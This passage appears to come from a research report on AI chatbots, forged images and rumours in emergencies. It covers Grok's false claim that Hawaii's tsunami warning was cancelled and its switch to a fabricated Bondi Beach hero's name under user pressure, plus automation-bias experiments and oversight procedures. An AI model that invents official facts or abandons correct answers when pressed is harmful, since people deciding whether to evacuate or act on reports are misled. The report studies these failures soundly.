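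At 1:25 pm Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula. While the tsunami crossed the Pacific, people on X asked Grok, the site's chatbot, whether Hawaii was in danger. *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, an SFGate article in The Star, reports that Grok repeatedly told them authorities had cancelled the warning. In one answer, it said the warning had been cancelled at 3:23 pm "after data showed no significant waves" and that Hawaii was safe.

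The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's Hawaii bulletins (2025) contradict this. The table combines them with a timeline from *PTWC Response as a US TWC* by McCreery, the centre's director.

| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:33 pm | The centre issues a tsunami watch |
| 2:43 pm | It raises the watch to a warning and expects the first wave at 7:17 pm |
| 3:23 pm | Grok's time for the cancellation; the centre issued no bulletin |
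| 3:51 pm | A bulletin confirms that the warning continues |
| 7:10 pm | The tsunami reaches Hawaii |
| 8:09 pm | A gauge on Maui records the highest water, 1.74 metres above normal |
| 10:38 pm | The centre downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 8:58 am, 30 July | It cancels the advisory |

A reader who had seen only the 2:43 bulletin could have spotted the error. At 3:23 the first wave was almost four hours away, so nobody could yet have known that it would do no harm. The available data also suggested that it might be dangerous. A deep-ocean sensor had measured a wave of 0.9 metres at 2:03 pm, and tsunamis are usually much smaller in deep water than at the coast.

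Grok might have used an old source. IBTimes UK's *Tsunami, Earthquake Warning In Hawaii Called Off* reports that the centre had issued a watch for Hawaii ten days earlier, after another Kamchatka earthquake, and cancelled it 39 minutes later when sea-level gauges showed no threat. Grok's explanation closely resembles that event, but the earlier alert was a watch, not a warning, and was cancelled at 9:42 pm.

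An AI system could also confuse places, because separate American centres warn different coasts. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) referred Hawaii to one set of messages and the West Coast and Alaska to another. At 3:27 pm Hawaii time, the National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska issued *Public Tsunami Message Number 3* (2025), which listed a warning only for the Aleutian Islands. A system that mistook this for a national list could conclude that Hawaii had no warning. It would still have had to make up the cancellation, since the centre's *NTWC Timeline of Products* shows that it cancelled nothing until 31 July.

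Neither explanation accounts for the time of 3:23 pm. The earthquake happened at 3:24 pm Alaska time, which may be a clue or a coincidence. Most likely, Grok attached a misread or invented time to the old cancellation, but only a record of the pages it retrieved could settle this. Four minutes after the false answer, Grok gave another user the correct information, that evacuations were under way. It could therefore access the right information, and a spot check at that moment would have found no error.

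The evidence about Google is weaker. Users complained that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, gave false information about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic had triggered the summary by adding "+ai" to the search. A Google spokesperson replied that Search updates quickly and now showed a dedicated alert, which doesn't explain the earlier answers.

There is no record of anyone staying on a beach because of either product. On Kauai alone, more than 1,800 people went to refuge areas, according to Kauai Now's *Tsunami advisory canceled for state of Hawaiʻi* (2025), and the tsunami did no major damage. Other users saw the opposite error that evening in AI-generated videos of giant waves, which drew millions of views, according to Beaty.

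A direct feed of official alerts prevents much of this. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed 69 real American weather alerts through an assistant built on Claude. Without access to the alerts, the assistant suggested that conditions were calm in 37.7 percent of cases, but with access it never did. Telling it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts did not help. Even with the feed, the assistant with a neutral prompt raised some alarm in 87.5 percent of the cases that had no alert. None of the false reassurances was an explicit denial, so the test did not reproduce an announcement like Grok's.

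### Hawaii's false missile alert, January 2018

An official feed can also be wrong. At 8:07 am on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false state warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Federal Communications Commission investigators found that a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had run an unannounced exercise during a shift change. The exercise's recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert told the agency that he had believed the attack was real.

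By about 8:10, state officials had confirmed with the US military that nobody had launched a missile. The agency posted a denial on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20, but the correction did not reach phones until 8:45. The agency had no message ready for a false alarm, and staff spent time working out how to send one. It later set up a quick way to cancel an alert and required two people to approve each one.

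For 25 minutes, the agency's alert system and its social media accounts contradicted each other. An aggregator that ranked formal alerts above posts would have kept reporting an attack, even though the newer post came from the same agency. News sites that quoted the alert were only repeating it. The independent evidence was the military's answer, which the public could not see.

People who took shelter at 8:07 acted reasonably. Sheltering for half an hour usually does far less harm than being outdoors in a nuclear attack, so even a small chance that the alert was real justified it. The agency's worst failure was its delay in correcting the alert after 8:10, when it already knew the alert was false.

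Software can also treat exercises as emergencies. Fadurudeen found that test messages from the US National Weather Service could enter the assistant's feed as real alerts, and calls this a common fault in such systems.

### Bondi Beach, December 2025

On the evening of 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, came out from behind a parked car and wrestled a gun from one of them. Video of this spread quickly.

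About three hours after the attack began, a link to a false account appeared on X. It led to an article that named the bystander as Edward Crabtree, a 43-year-old IT worker. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) reconstructs what followed:

| Sydney time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:46 pm, Sunday | The article is on X by this time |
| 12:20 am, Monday | Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, identifies it as a fabrication |
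| 12:25 am | Grok tells a user that Crabtree disarmed the gunman |
| Over the next hour or so | Grok repeats the claim, then gives both names, then calls the Crabtree story fake |
| 4 am | Grok again presents the story as true |

Anyone who opened the article could have found reasons to doubt it without knowing the bystander's name. In *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, Atkinson (2025) notes that the site was registered on the day of the attack to an address in Iceland. The article wrongly put the shooting on Saturday afternoon. It also described the bystander pinning the gunman down until others came to help, but the video shows the gunman walking away. The site's address imitated that of a real news outlet, The Daily Aus, and Grok later named that outlet as the source of the story, so a reader who trusted the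 name and did not open the link would have missed the article's errors.

Users could also talk Grok out of a correct answer. Misbar's *How Grok and Social Media Fueled Misinformation After Bondi Beach Attack* (2025) describes an exchange in which Grok first named Ahmed, citing ABC News among others. A user then insisted, without evidence, that the name was Crabtree and accused ABC of having an agenda, and Grok switched to Crabtree. An analyst in an operations centre who disputes a correct summary could likewise cause the AI to change it, and mistake the change for confirmation.

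Grok also rejected genuine footage. It described the video of the struggle as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree and suggested that it might be staged, according to *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star. Grok said that another scene from the attack showed a cyclone, and corrected itself only when a user pressed it. Pressure from users therefore led to one correction and one new error, depending on whether the user was right.

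*Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* (Silk, 2025) reports that X users corrected the palm-tree answer with an attached note confirming that the video was real. Other people used Grok's errors as evidence for a rumor that a wounded survivor was an actor, sharing an answer in which Grok had called a real photograph of him staged or fake. Somebody also circulated an AI-generated picture of a person painting blood on the survivor's face.

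Six weeks earlier, AI tools had made the opposite mistake, treating a fake image as real. After a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon in England, Grok told users that an AI-generated picture of an injured man appeared to be genuine. Google Lens, an image search tool, described the same picture as a still from a BBC report, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025). If a tool makes both mistakes, its answer gives a commander little reason to change their mind, at least until somebody measures how often it makes each one.

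As in Boston, a false name was attached to a real person's actions, but this time the lie denied someone credit instead of making someone a suspect. The practical harm from the Crabtree story is uncertain. According to the Startup Daily article, Grok's version probably didn't spread far, because people mostly seemed to use it to support what they already believed. None of these reports describes a police decision that relied on the story.

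Even careful sources can seem to contradict each other in the first days of an emergency. On 15 December, AAP published two fact checks, one reporting at least 15 dead and the other at least 16, perhaps because one count included a gunman who had died. An aggregator should check whom each figure includes before it reports that the sources disagree or picks the higher number.

### Lancaster, December 2025

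At 11:23 pm on 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in northern England. It struck near the coastal village of Silverdale, according to British Geological Survey data in the Jersey Evening Post's *Did the earth move for you* (2025). A picture then appeared on social media that seemed to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge, which carries the railway over the river at Lancaster.

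Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 12:30 am and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge, according to Misbar's *UK Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image Bridge Collapse Circulates* (2025). Engineers inspected the bridge and found it intact. The stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, as 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* reports.

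The rail minister defended the decision in *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament (Hendy, 2025). Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Its teams stop or slow trains while they investigate such reports. They send engineers to look and, before the engineers arrive, start checking the report against information from drivers, cameras and sensors on the structure.

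Network Rail's decision to stop trains was sound. Earthquakes of this size rarely damage bridges, so the picture was unlikely to be real even before anyone examined it. But delaying night trains does very little harm compared with a train running onto a broken bridge, so stopping them would have been justified even if the chance of damage was well below 1 percent. If the picture had been real, waiting for an expert to authenticate it could have killed people. The picture turned out to be fake, but nobody at Network Rail knew that at 12:30, so this doesn't make the decision worse.

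It is harder to judge whether the stoppage had to last as long as it did. The report came an hour after the earthquake. If a train had crossed the bridge in that hour and its driver had noticed nothing, that would have been good evidence that the bridge was standing. Footage from a working camera could have been even better evidence. Hendy lists such checks as part of the general procedure but does not say which ones the staff used that night or what they found. An inspection may have been necessary anyway, because a camera cannot show that a bridge's supports are sound.

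Beyond Radio's *Tremor felt across Morecambe Bay after minor earthquake* relayed the authorities' statement that they had no reports of structural damage. At 12:30 am that would have been weak reassurance, because few people look at railway bridges at that hour.

Nobody has established who made the picture, or how. The law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) describes it as digitally altered and suspected to be AI-generated, and notes that no formal investigation had begun two weeks after the incident. Whether AI was used hardly mattered to Network Rail's decision, since a picture made without it would have required the same inspection.

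### Hurricane Helene, 2024

Hurricane Helene brought as much as 30 inches of rain to western North Carolina in late September 2024. Within hours, emergency operators in Rutherford County received more than 500 requests to find missing people, while fallen phone masts kept many residents from calling anyone. *After the Flood Came the Lies* (Long, 2026) describes how the county's emergency manager asked Kerry Giles, who normally ran public transport, to answer the phones, handle the press and inform the public. A tree had fallen on her house and others blocked her way out, but she became responsible for checking claims when the county most needed it.

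Rumors soon spread that FEMA would give survivors no more than $750, and that the government meant to seize land in the damaged village of Chimney Rock. In an email on 12 October, a US Forest Service official passed on a report that soldiers had met two trucks of armed militia who were hunting FEMA staff. FEMA pulled back crews in the area and, for a few days, replaced door-to-door visits with fixed sites that survivors had to go to.

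The sheriff's office then found that the threat came from one man, not truckloads of militia. Deputies had arrested him with a rifle and a handgun. The report had passed through soldiers and another agency before it reached FEMA, and by then it had become exaggerated. An aggregator would still have seen a federal email and several agencies acting on it, which looks like strong corroboration.

The first withdrawal was reasonable, because even one armed man can kill an aid worker. Knowing how many people were involved mattered for the next decision, which was how large an area to avoid and for how long. The caution made it harder for survivors to get help, especially those who couldn't travel to a fixed site, but no published data show how many delayed applying or gave up.

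By September 2026, officials told Long that, by their own assessment, they were better prepared for such rumors. Conditions elsewhere have become harder. Bittle (2026) reports in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* that rumors spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up, that budget cuts have left government agencies short of staff, and that large platforms have given up on moderation. Bittle also describes a rumor after the 2023 Maui fires that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. This rumor is so similar to the one in Chimney Rock that an agency could write and translate its answer before the next disaster.

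### Cases from August to November 2026

More recent cases mostly involve forged warnings. In August 2026, Chinese authorities published 15 cases of disaster rumors. Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors* (2026) describes a man in Shenzhen who used AI to alter official typhoon notices and posted them to attract views, and someone in another city who made false notices of school and business closures. An aggregator that recognised official notices by their layout would have accepted these forgeries, but one that checked the issuing office's website would not have found them there. The state-run newspaper reports that the Shenzhen posts affected relief operations but does not describe how. That claim comes from the authorities, who were also justifying the penalties they had imposed.

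In September, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) warned American readers about viral videos with invented severe-weather alerts, each aimed at one state. The fact-checkers covered the whole pattern in one article, which is sensible when a hoaxer can make videos for every state faster than anyone can refute them.

Two cases from November show how little detail early reports may contain. In the first, officials in Fannin County, Georgia, warned that fabricated images and false reports were complicating flood recovery, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery* (2026). The article doesn't identify any of the false claims or any crew they delayed. In the second case, social media posts predicted a secret national emergency and urged Americans to prepare for 90 days without outside supplies. Raw Story's *'Secret emergency'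 doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026) describes officials hurrying to respond. Such a rumor is hard to refute because believers expect officials to deny it.

In potentially the most serious recent case, a chatbot reportedly put false information into a US intelligence report. If this is accurate, later readers would have had every reason to trust the error because it was in an official assessment. But the case is also among the least certain. *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (Greenbaum, 2026) relays it second-hand, so it should count as a claim to investigate until the original evidence is public.

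### The limits of incident records

Several organisations collect such cases in databases, but an entry may overstate what is known. The OECD hosts a monitor that labels news stories automatically. Its page on the Lancaster case, *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services*, states as fact that AI generated the picture, although this was only suspected. The page lists 11 articles about the event. The software classified a Yahoo story as an AI incident, but classified a BBC story with the same headline and date as background information. A researcher counting incidents by article would get a different total depending on which copy they read.

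Human writers can word claims more carefully. The AI Incident Database's *Google AI* page has an entry on chatbot errors after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The entry repeatedly uses "reportedly" and "allegedly", and lists only one report as its basis.

Incident counts don't measure a system's failure rate. If one chatbot answers a million questions about a tsunami and gets one in a thousand wrong, it produces 1,000 wrong answers. Another that answers a thousand questions and gets one in ten wrong produces only 100. The first chatbot is far more reliable, but it will probably appear in more news stories. Grok's errors are also easier to document because it often answers in public, where anyone can take a screenshot, while most other chatbots answer in private. Its frequent appearance in these cases is a good reason to test it, but doesn't establish that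 it is worse than its competitors.

Successful uses of AI summaries are rarely documented. Grok's correct answer about the tsunami is on record only because a journalist writing about its errors looked for it. If an analyst used an AI summary to find a family on a roof, the news might report the rescue without mentioning the software. An error that somebody caught before acting on it would probably not be reported.

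The records also can't show what would have happened otherwise. Hawaii's residents had sirens, phone alerts and television as well as Grok, so a person who stayed at home might have done so without Grok. Trains in Lancaster might have run normally if nobody had posted the picture, or engineers might have stopped them later to inspect the line after the earthquake. To estimate the effect of an AI summary, an agency would need to keep the version that the duty officer read, the time of each decision, and a note of what the officer would have done without the summary.

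Such records would fill the largest gap in these cases. Apart from the unconfirmed intelligence report, none involves an AI aggregator that professionals used to direct a response. The others concern public chatbots, forged images, a badly run drill and a threat that grew as agencies passed it on. An aggregator could make or repeat all of these errors, but these cases don't show how often trained staff would catch them.

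## Surveys and experiments on the people who check

Whether staff catch a mistake in an AI summary depends on how much time they have, what the screen shows them and how much they already trust the system. Surveys of emergency managers cover their time and habits. Experiments measure how often people notice wrong AI answers, but the most detailed recent ones tested online workers rather than emergency responders.

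### What emergency managers say about checking posts

Purohit and colleagues used 153 of the 160 replies to their 2022 survey. More than three quarters of respondents said their agencies used social media daily or weekly. When asked what for, respondents gave communication with the public in about a third of their answers, monitoring a particular incident in 24 percent, and continuous monitoring in less than 20 percent. Many agencies therefore probably start reading posts closely only once an emergency has begun, when staff have the least time to learn which accounts are reliable.

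Over 60 percent of the survey answers about roles described people with several jobs, so the person reading posts may also be writing press releases. Lack of staff or management support made up 36 percent of the answers about the most critical barriers to using social media in an operations centre, and unverified information or sources made up 29 percent. These barriers are connected because verifying posts takes staff time.

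The interviews give a better idea of how agencies check. One interviewee said that state agencies had to confirm information from social media before displaying it. A county official described flagging posts that gave no location and asking the writers where they were, but people often did not want to give the government their information. Asking worked well for the volunteers in Haiti, but it may work less well for an agency that people distrust. A meteorologist valued videos because they show how deep the water is and whether it is entering houses. In one county, pictures and videos revealed many more flooded places than people had reported.

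The interviewee who spoke about state agencies also described a reporting chain that avoids anonymous posts. Trained community volunteers photograph what is happening and send the pictures to their fire department, which passes them to the transport department. A photograph from a known person at the scene is usually much better evidence than another anonymous post.

The survey is more useful for identifying obstacles than for estimating how common they are. Purohit and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional mailing lists and LinkedIn, which probably favoured people with an interest in social media. The United States accounted for 47 percent of the responses and Portugal for 36 percent. Respondents could skip questions, and some questions had as few as 83 answers.

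### AI in small emergency offices

*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) draws on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, held between December 2025 and March 2026. It reports that officials from 14 American jurisdictions, regardless of size, named situational awareness as their top challenge. One county official complained, "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026." Some feared that they would misjudge an important sign among the noise and then do the wrong thing, or nothing.

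Participants mentioned language models more often than any other AI tool. Some used a model their organisation had approved, while others, or their staff, used personal accounts. Managers without an official tool worried that staff, particularly less experienced ones, would miss errors in a model's output and base recommendations on them.

One jurisdiction has a "trust but verify" approach, in which an experienced planner checks a model's output about an emergency plan. This is sensible for a plan, which can usually wait until the planner is free, but it would be much harder for hundreds of claims during a flood. Many offices also have nobody to do the checking. According to figures that Greenberg and Anderson cite, more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff.

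The workshops may overstate enthusiasm for AI, because the project that organised them exists to promote its use in emergencies. Other studies suggest less enthusiasm. When Deloitte's *National Risk Study 2025* asked state emergency managers about their priorities, AI appeared only in a long list of "other" answers. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also drew on workshops with American emergency managers and found that most were cautious about AI, citing bias and a lack of transparency.

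Despite their caution, agencies are using AI before they are ready to check it. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* describes a survey of 1,975 people in policing, corrections, emergency communications, fire and ambulance services. Nearly 60 percent reported staff shortages, and agencies were adopting AI without consistent policies or training. PowerDMS sells software to such agencies, so it has an interest in pointing out these gaps. But *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem among buyers, who have little time, technical capacity or standardised information about how products perform. A manager who wants to know how often a summarizing tool is wrong may have to rely on what the seller says.

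Banning AI does not solve this either, because staff may use it anyway, and an agency can hardly train them to check a tool it forbids. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that experts believe its use is already widespread. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate AI-generated graphic of where dangerous winds might strike.

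Staff also want to know who will take the blame for an error, a concern that municipal workers raised in a pilot described in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026). The researchers responded by logging the time, model version and data sources of every recommendation, which raised staff trust to an average of 4.4 out of 5. The log makes errors easier to trace. The trust rating doesn't measure how often the recommendations were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

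### Public trust in AI-written warnings

The public must also trust warnings that agencies write with AI, because the warnings help only if people act on them. Texas Connect (2025) reports on a survey of residents of Austin, Texas, who spoke Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese or Korean. Trust in AI differed between groups. The researchers had trouble recruiting people from communities that trusted institutions less, so the survey may well overstate how much the city's residents trust official messages.

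Disclosing the use of AI seems safer than having somebody discover it. In an experiment on public health messages, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al.) found that readers did not suspect AI in professional-quality text when nobody mentioned it. If they later learned that AI had been used, their trust in the source fell substantially.

Labeling a message as AI-generated may have little effect on whether people believe it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, with and without a label, and found that the label did not make the messages less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). This is reassuring for an agency whose warning is correct, but it also means that a label may do little to protect readers from a warning that is wrong.

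Neither experiment tested people who were deciding whether to leave their homes. Evidence from journalism doesn't fill this gap, because few of the ten disclosure studies in the review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* separated the effect of labeling a text as AI-written from the effect of who actually wrote it. *To run or not to run* describes a plan for a more relevant experiment, in which 420 people would see a hurricane alert from either an AI system or a person, with either the correct shelter address or a wrong one. The researchers predicted that mistakes by AI would damage trust more than mistakes by people.

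### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking that it is correct and complete. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish two kinds of error that result. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, for example when a summary says a flooded road is open and a dispatcher sends an ambulance down it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag, for example when a summary leaves out a village with no phone service and nobody asks about it.

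Checking every sentence of a summary can catch an error such as naming the wrong road, but it can't reveal that a village has been left out. To find omissions, someone has to compare the summary with something else, such as a list of all the villages in the flood's path.

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is usually right, often because it has given too many false alarms. Agencies therefore need staff whose trust matches the system's reliability, which is difficult if nobody has measured that reliability.

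Much of the early research was on pilots, doctors and soldiers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who explained over-reliance as a problem of limited attention. People are especially likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot of other things to think about, as people in most operations centres do during a disaster.

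The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took even a small amount of extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. So if an aggregator's users can approve a claim with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, they will probably approve too many claims.

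### Persuasive explanations

Many AI tools explain why an answer is right. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people check answers. The 162 participants, all American online workers, each judged 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, one saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and one saw only an AI-written explanation of the answer.

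The researchers published each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted the AI's answers. Those two figures are enough to estimate how many errors each group caught. If w is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and 30 percent of all answers were wrong, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = 0.3 × (2w − 1)

For the group with AI explanations, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so w is about 0.6. This means the group accepted roughly 60 percent of the wrong answers.

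| What participants saw | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | about 40% | about 2% |

People given an AI explanation instead of the full article checked answers faster but caught only about 40 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 74 percent for people who had the article. The explanations also led people to reject fewer right answers, so the groups' overall accuracy was similar enough that the differences could be chance. An agency that measured only overall accuracy could easily miss that its checkers were catching fewer wrong answers.

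Participants who missed most of the errors felt about as sure as everyone else, with average confidence at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. The group with explanations also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more.

The explanations in this test were unusually one-sided. The researchers had told a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to justify each answer even if it was wrong, although participants had been told that a different AI would check the answer. A stronger model told to look for errors might help more than it hurts. However, the explanations did more harm to accuracy on lists and summaries, which are both common in situation reports. They did little harm on simple facts, such as where a study took place.

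The finding fits an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, which Irons and colleagues cite. In that experiment, people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model's output supported them. It had only 16 people in each condition, so the newer result is valuable as a larger test of a similar effect.

Explanations can be harmful, but *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which they reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. An analyst can check an explanation such as "the street sign in the lower left corner reads Mill Lane" by looking at that corner of the photograph, whereas "several consistent reports support this location" gives them nothing to look at.

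### Links that people do not open

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with links to sources. The study asked 308 American online workers eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from AI tools available in mid-2024, and half of these answers were wrong.

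| The AI's answer came with | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 22% |
| An explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| An explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, which partly explains the low scores in the last column. The differences between rows are more informative. Links alone helped people whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both links and an explanation did hardly any better than people who saw neither. Most AI summaries with citations resemble the last row.

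The links did not help more partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but did not open any. Across all questions with links, people who opened them took 2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1 for those who did not. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of the difference may be because more careful people opened them.

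Most of these links also led to accurate and relevant pages. In an emergency, a link may lead to a post by someone who copied the claim, and the post will look like confirmation to an analyst who opens it.

### Showing doubt and judging first

Visible contradictions seem to make people more careful. In a study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants answered correctly 30 percent of the time after a contradictory explanation and 17 percent after a consistent one.

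This is a reason for aggregators to show conflicting reports instead of merging them into one account. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Irons and colleagues mention a more deliberate approach, in which the AI argues both for and against a claim. Earlier research suggests that this can reduce over-reliance but does not eliminate it.

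Evidence on confidence displays is mixed. Kim and colleagues reviewed experiments in which a model highlighted uncertain passages or expressed doubt in words, and found that only some methods helped people rely on the model appropriately. Irons and colleagues cite a finding that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", lowered trust in the AI and made users more accurate. The models in these experiments are now old. A confidence display also helps little if too many claims get the top score, as happened with the earthquake posts.

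Another method, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, probably because people who have formed their own view notice when the AI disagrees with it. Neither Irons and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested this method, so their experiments don't show how well it works with newer language models.

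It would also be hard to use for a whole summary, since nobody can read hundreds of posts and form a view of them first. But an officer could read the five original posts about a bridge and write down whether it has probably collapsed before opening the AI's assessment. That would take a minute or two and might be worth doing before diverting a rescue crew.

### Whether professionals would do better

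Online workers may have little reason to check carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who had no stake or expertise in what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also did this, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

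Emergency staff, who know the area and have good reason to care whether a road is open, may therefore catch more errors than the participants in the experiments above. But experts do not always judge information more reliably. In Kelly and colleagues' tests of the Admiralty code, intelligence analysts behaved much like everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis, where the users are usually trained.

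Emergency staff also work under time pressure, which neither of the two recent experiments studied. Irons and colleagues left the question about time pressure out of their workload survey because it was not relevant to the task. A dispatcher has more reason to check than an online worker but less time, and these experiments don't show which matters more.

The error rate is another difference. The AI was wrong 30 percent of the time in one experiment and half the time in the other. If only one claim in 20 is wrong, staff may stop looking closely after a long run of correct claims.

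No experiment described here measured how often dispatchers, responders or intelligence analysts catch errors in an AI summary of an emergency. Research on the tools has a similar gap. In *Analyzing Social Media to Infer Mental Health Status and Affective States*, Müller, Tomczyk and Fiedrich reviewed 179 studies that used social media to learn how people were coping with disasters. None analysed posts in real time, and few included the views of the people who would use the results.

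### The cost of checking everything

Managers generally expect a person to verify what AI produces. Greenberg and Anderson recommend that someone validate an AI output before anyone acts on it. The experiments suggest that people following this rule will catch some errors and miss many others, depending on what they see. A more basic problem is that checking takes more time than most agencies have.

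In an invented example, an aggregator lists 200 claims an hour, 5 percent of them wrong, and each check takes three minutes. Checking every claim would take ten staff hours for every hour of reports and would find at most ten errors. One person could check 20 claims an hour and, if they picked claims at random, would encounter about one error. If they worked through the list in order, they would check 160 claims in an eight-hour shift, all from the first hour of reports.

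The table applies the estimated rates from Irons and colleagues' experiment to 200 claims, ten of which are wrong. At those rates, even ten people would not catch all ten errors.

| What the checkers see | Errors caught | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | 7 | 17 |
| Relevant passages | 8 | 30 |
| AI explanation | 4 | 4 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because people would probably reject fewer claims if they knew that errors were rare. But they show why an agency should count both kinds of mistake. Compared with the full source, passages help people catch one more error but also lead them to reject 13 more true claims, one of which could be a report of a family on a roof. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who approved all 200 claims without reading them would be right 95 percent of the time.

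Checking whether a claim is faithful to its source can take much less than three minutes. At the speeds in the experiment, comparing 200 claims with their full sources would take about two and a half staff hours, which is still too much for an office with one employee. Checking the sources themselves usually takes longer, so most agencies can do it for only a small share of claims.

Choosing which claims to check can therefore help more than checking slightly faster. If a checker catches 80 percent of the errors they look at, 20 random checks an hour will catch slightly less than one error. If the agency could identify a group of 20 claims that contained half of the errors, the same person would catch four in that hour. Some errors also matter much more than others, so a claim about the only road to the hospital may deserve a check before several claims about closed shops.

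## Procedures for overseeing an AI picture of an emergency

An agency that can check only a few claims needs to decide in advance which actions must wait for a check and how much work the software may do alone. The evidence for such procedures comes mostly from decision theory, laboratory tests and practice in other fields, with hardly any from trials in real emergencies.

### How much work to hand over

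Angelidis and colleagues propose that an AI agent working with satellite images should earn its autonomy one level at a time. They name each level after the role the person still has.

| The person is | The agent | Evidence the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finds images and answers simple questions | It reports when no suitable image exists |
| Collaborator | Drafts a product, such as a flood map, for an analyst to edit | Its drafts are accurate and mark where they are uncertain |
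| Consultant | Carries out several steps, with set points where an analyst looks at the work | It is repeatedly right on past emergencies and abstains when it should |
| Approver | Produces a finished map for a person to approve | It agrees with analysts in live emergencies, and rerunning its evidence gives the same result |
| Observer | Acts without approval | Continuous monitoring, and only for tasks where mistakes do little harm |

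The same levels could apply to an aggregator of posts. The person is an operator if the aggregator only collects posts that mention a hospital, and an approver if it sends a complete situation report for the person to sign. One product can work at different levels for different tasks, so an agency might let it discard advertisements unsupervised but have an analyst edit every sentence about casualties.

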